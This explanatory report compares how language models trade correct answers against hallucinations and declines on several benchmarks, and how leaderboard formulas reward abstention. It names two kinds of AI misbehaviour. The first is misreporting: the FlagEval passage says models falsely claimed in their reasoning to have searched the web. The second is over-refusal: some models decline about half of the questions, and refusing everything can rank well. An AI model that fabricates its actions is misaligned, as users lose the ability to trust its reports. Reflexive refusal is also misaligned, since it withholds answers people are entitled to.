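Fable gave about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones, so which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The two tie when the penalty is a little over half a point, at which a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above about 35%. Jackson and colleagues suggested a half-point penalty as a possible future change, partly because a model that refuses everything ranks so high under the full-point penalty. With a half-point penalty, the two models would have scored almost the same.

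Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered about half of them. On the older set in September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, and a model that small is unlikely to know many answers that experts find hard, so it probably declined nearly everything. A low hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless accuracy is reported with it.

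These questions are obscure in a different sense from PopQA's. A specialist would know the answers, and many concern legal cases or software versions rather than little-known people. Artificial Analysis doesn't sort the questions by how often their subjects appear in text, so the scores don't show whether models decline more as subjects become more obscure.

### How often models decline questions about random entities

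KGHaluBench is more relevant to obscure entities because it draws its subjects at random from Wikidata and favours less common types. It estimates each subject's popularity from page views, links and other counts, but uses the estimate only to adjust the overall score. The researchers tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs of 150 questions each.

| Model | Declined | Described the wrong thing (share of attempts) | Weighted accuracy |
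|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 21.6% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 14.2% | 61.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini score almost the same but behave very differently. About a third of GPT-5-mini's points came from declining to answer. It described the wrong thing on about 4% of all questions, compared with about 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. Users who can't check the answers would probably prefer GPT-5-mini, but users who want a starting point for their own search might not.

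GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, declined more than half of the questions and still described the wrong thing in half of the answers it gave. Either it chose badly which questions to decline, or it knew very little about any of these subjects.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the two small models that recognised the same share of subjects, differ in weighted accuracy as well as in how often they hallucinated. Llama scored 28.9% and Gemma 19.5%. Because abstaining earns a point, which makes guessing less attractive, a model that declined every question would score about 33%. That is higher than the scores of both models and four others, which together make up a quarter of the models tested.

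The automated grading adds some error. One step classifies each response as an abstention, a description of the right subject or a description of the wrong one, and it agreed with human judgement 79% of the time. The step that checks facts agreed 88% of the time. A small difference between two models on this benchmark therefore means little.

Some reasoning models seldom use the option to decline. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested reasoning models on small sets of newly collected problems, with four attempts at each. A language model then examined the written reasoning and often found clear doubt followed by a definite answer, as in the ladder problem from *AbstentionBench*. The team concluded that many leading models did not seem to know when to abstain.

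The team also found that many models claimed in their reasoning to have searched the web when they had no access to it. On a question about a minor painter, such a claim could make an invented date look verified. The test sets are small (one has 41 problems), and the models date from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released late that year, solved most of the text problems in a single trial, so the findings may not describe later models.

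### Do scoreboards and developers now count abstention?

When Kalai and colleagues surveyed leaderboards in mid-2025, only one of the ten benchmarks gave any credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis now gives some in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests that it uses to rank models overall. AA-Omniscience supplies 15 of the index's 100 points:

points = 10C + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

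A model that declines everything gets 5 of the 15 points. The formula also gives models that are already accurate almost no benefit for correctly answering questions they had previously declined. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31 because fewer questions would remain in the denominator, which would subtract about 0.11 points. The published figures are rounded, so the true net effect may be slightly positive or negative. Using the net score directly would avoid the problem.

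Only 5% of the index rewards declining in this way. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Its prompt asks for a confidence score, but only correct answers count.

OpenAI set a precedent by reporting abstention, accuracy and errors together in its 2025 GPT-5 system card, but one company's document doesn't establish a general practice. Results from a single outside tester are more useful for comparing companies because every model gets the same questions and instructions. They aren't fully neutral, though. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might suit OpenAI's models, and the current grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also an OpenAI model.

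### Why the scores can't identify a training step

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come closest to isolating a change in abstention. From the older model to the newer one, accuracy fell by one point and wrong answers fell by 18 points. The newer model therefore declined about 19 more questions in every 100, and if both models knew the same facts, it would have answered only about one of those correctly. Declining 19 questions at random would have lost about 11 correct answers, since Gemini 3 Pro was right on 58% of its attempts. The newer model seems to have been selective about which questions it declined, as a developer would hope from a reward that penalises errors.

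But it might also have learned more facts, and the correct answers it gained would hide the ones it withheld. The scores don't show whether Google changed the pretraining data, the instruction examples, the reward, the amount of reasoning or several of these at once. Researchers could compare Tülu 3 checkpoints that differed by one stage of training, but no such series exists for the commercial models in these tables.

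Outside testers may be evaluating more than one model under a single name. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 with a "Default Fallback", and it listed the earlier Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, which suggests that a second model may answer some of the questions. Reasoning settings also affect scores, though not always by much. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on its high setting and 43 on a higher one.

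Size and developer don't fully explain the differences between models either. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In KGHaluBench, the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 declined 31% and 38% of the questions, while the later 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 declined only 6%. Size can't easily explain why the middle-sized model declined the fewest, so a change in post-training is a plausible cause. To test this, researchers would need to run the same questions on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which the benchmark left out.
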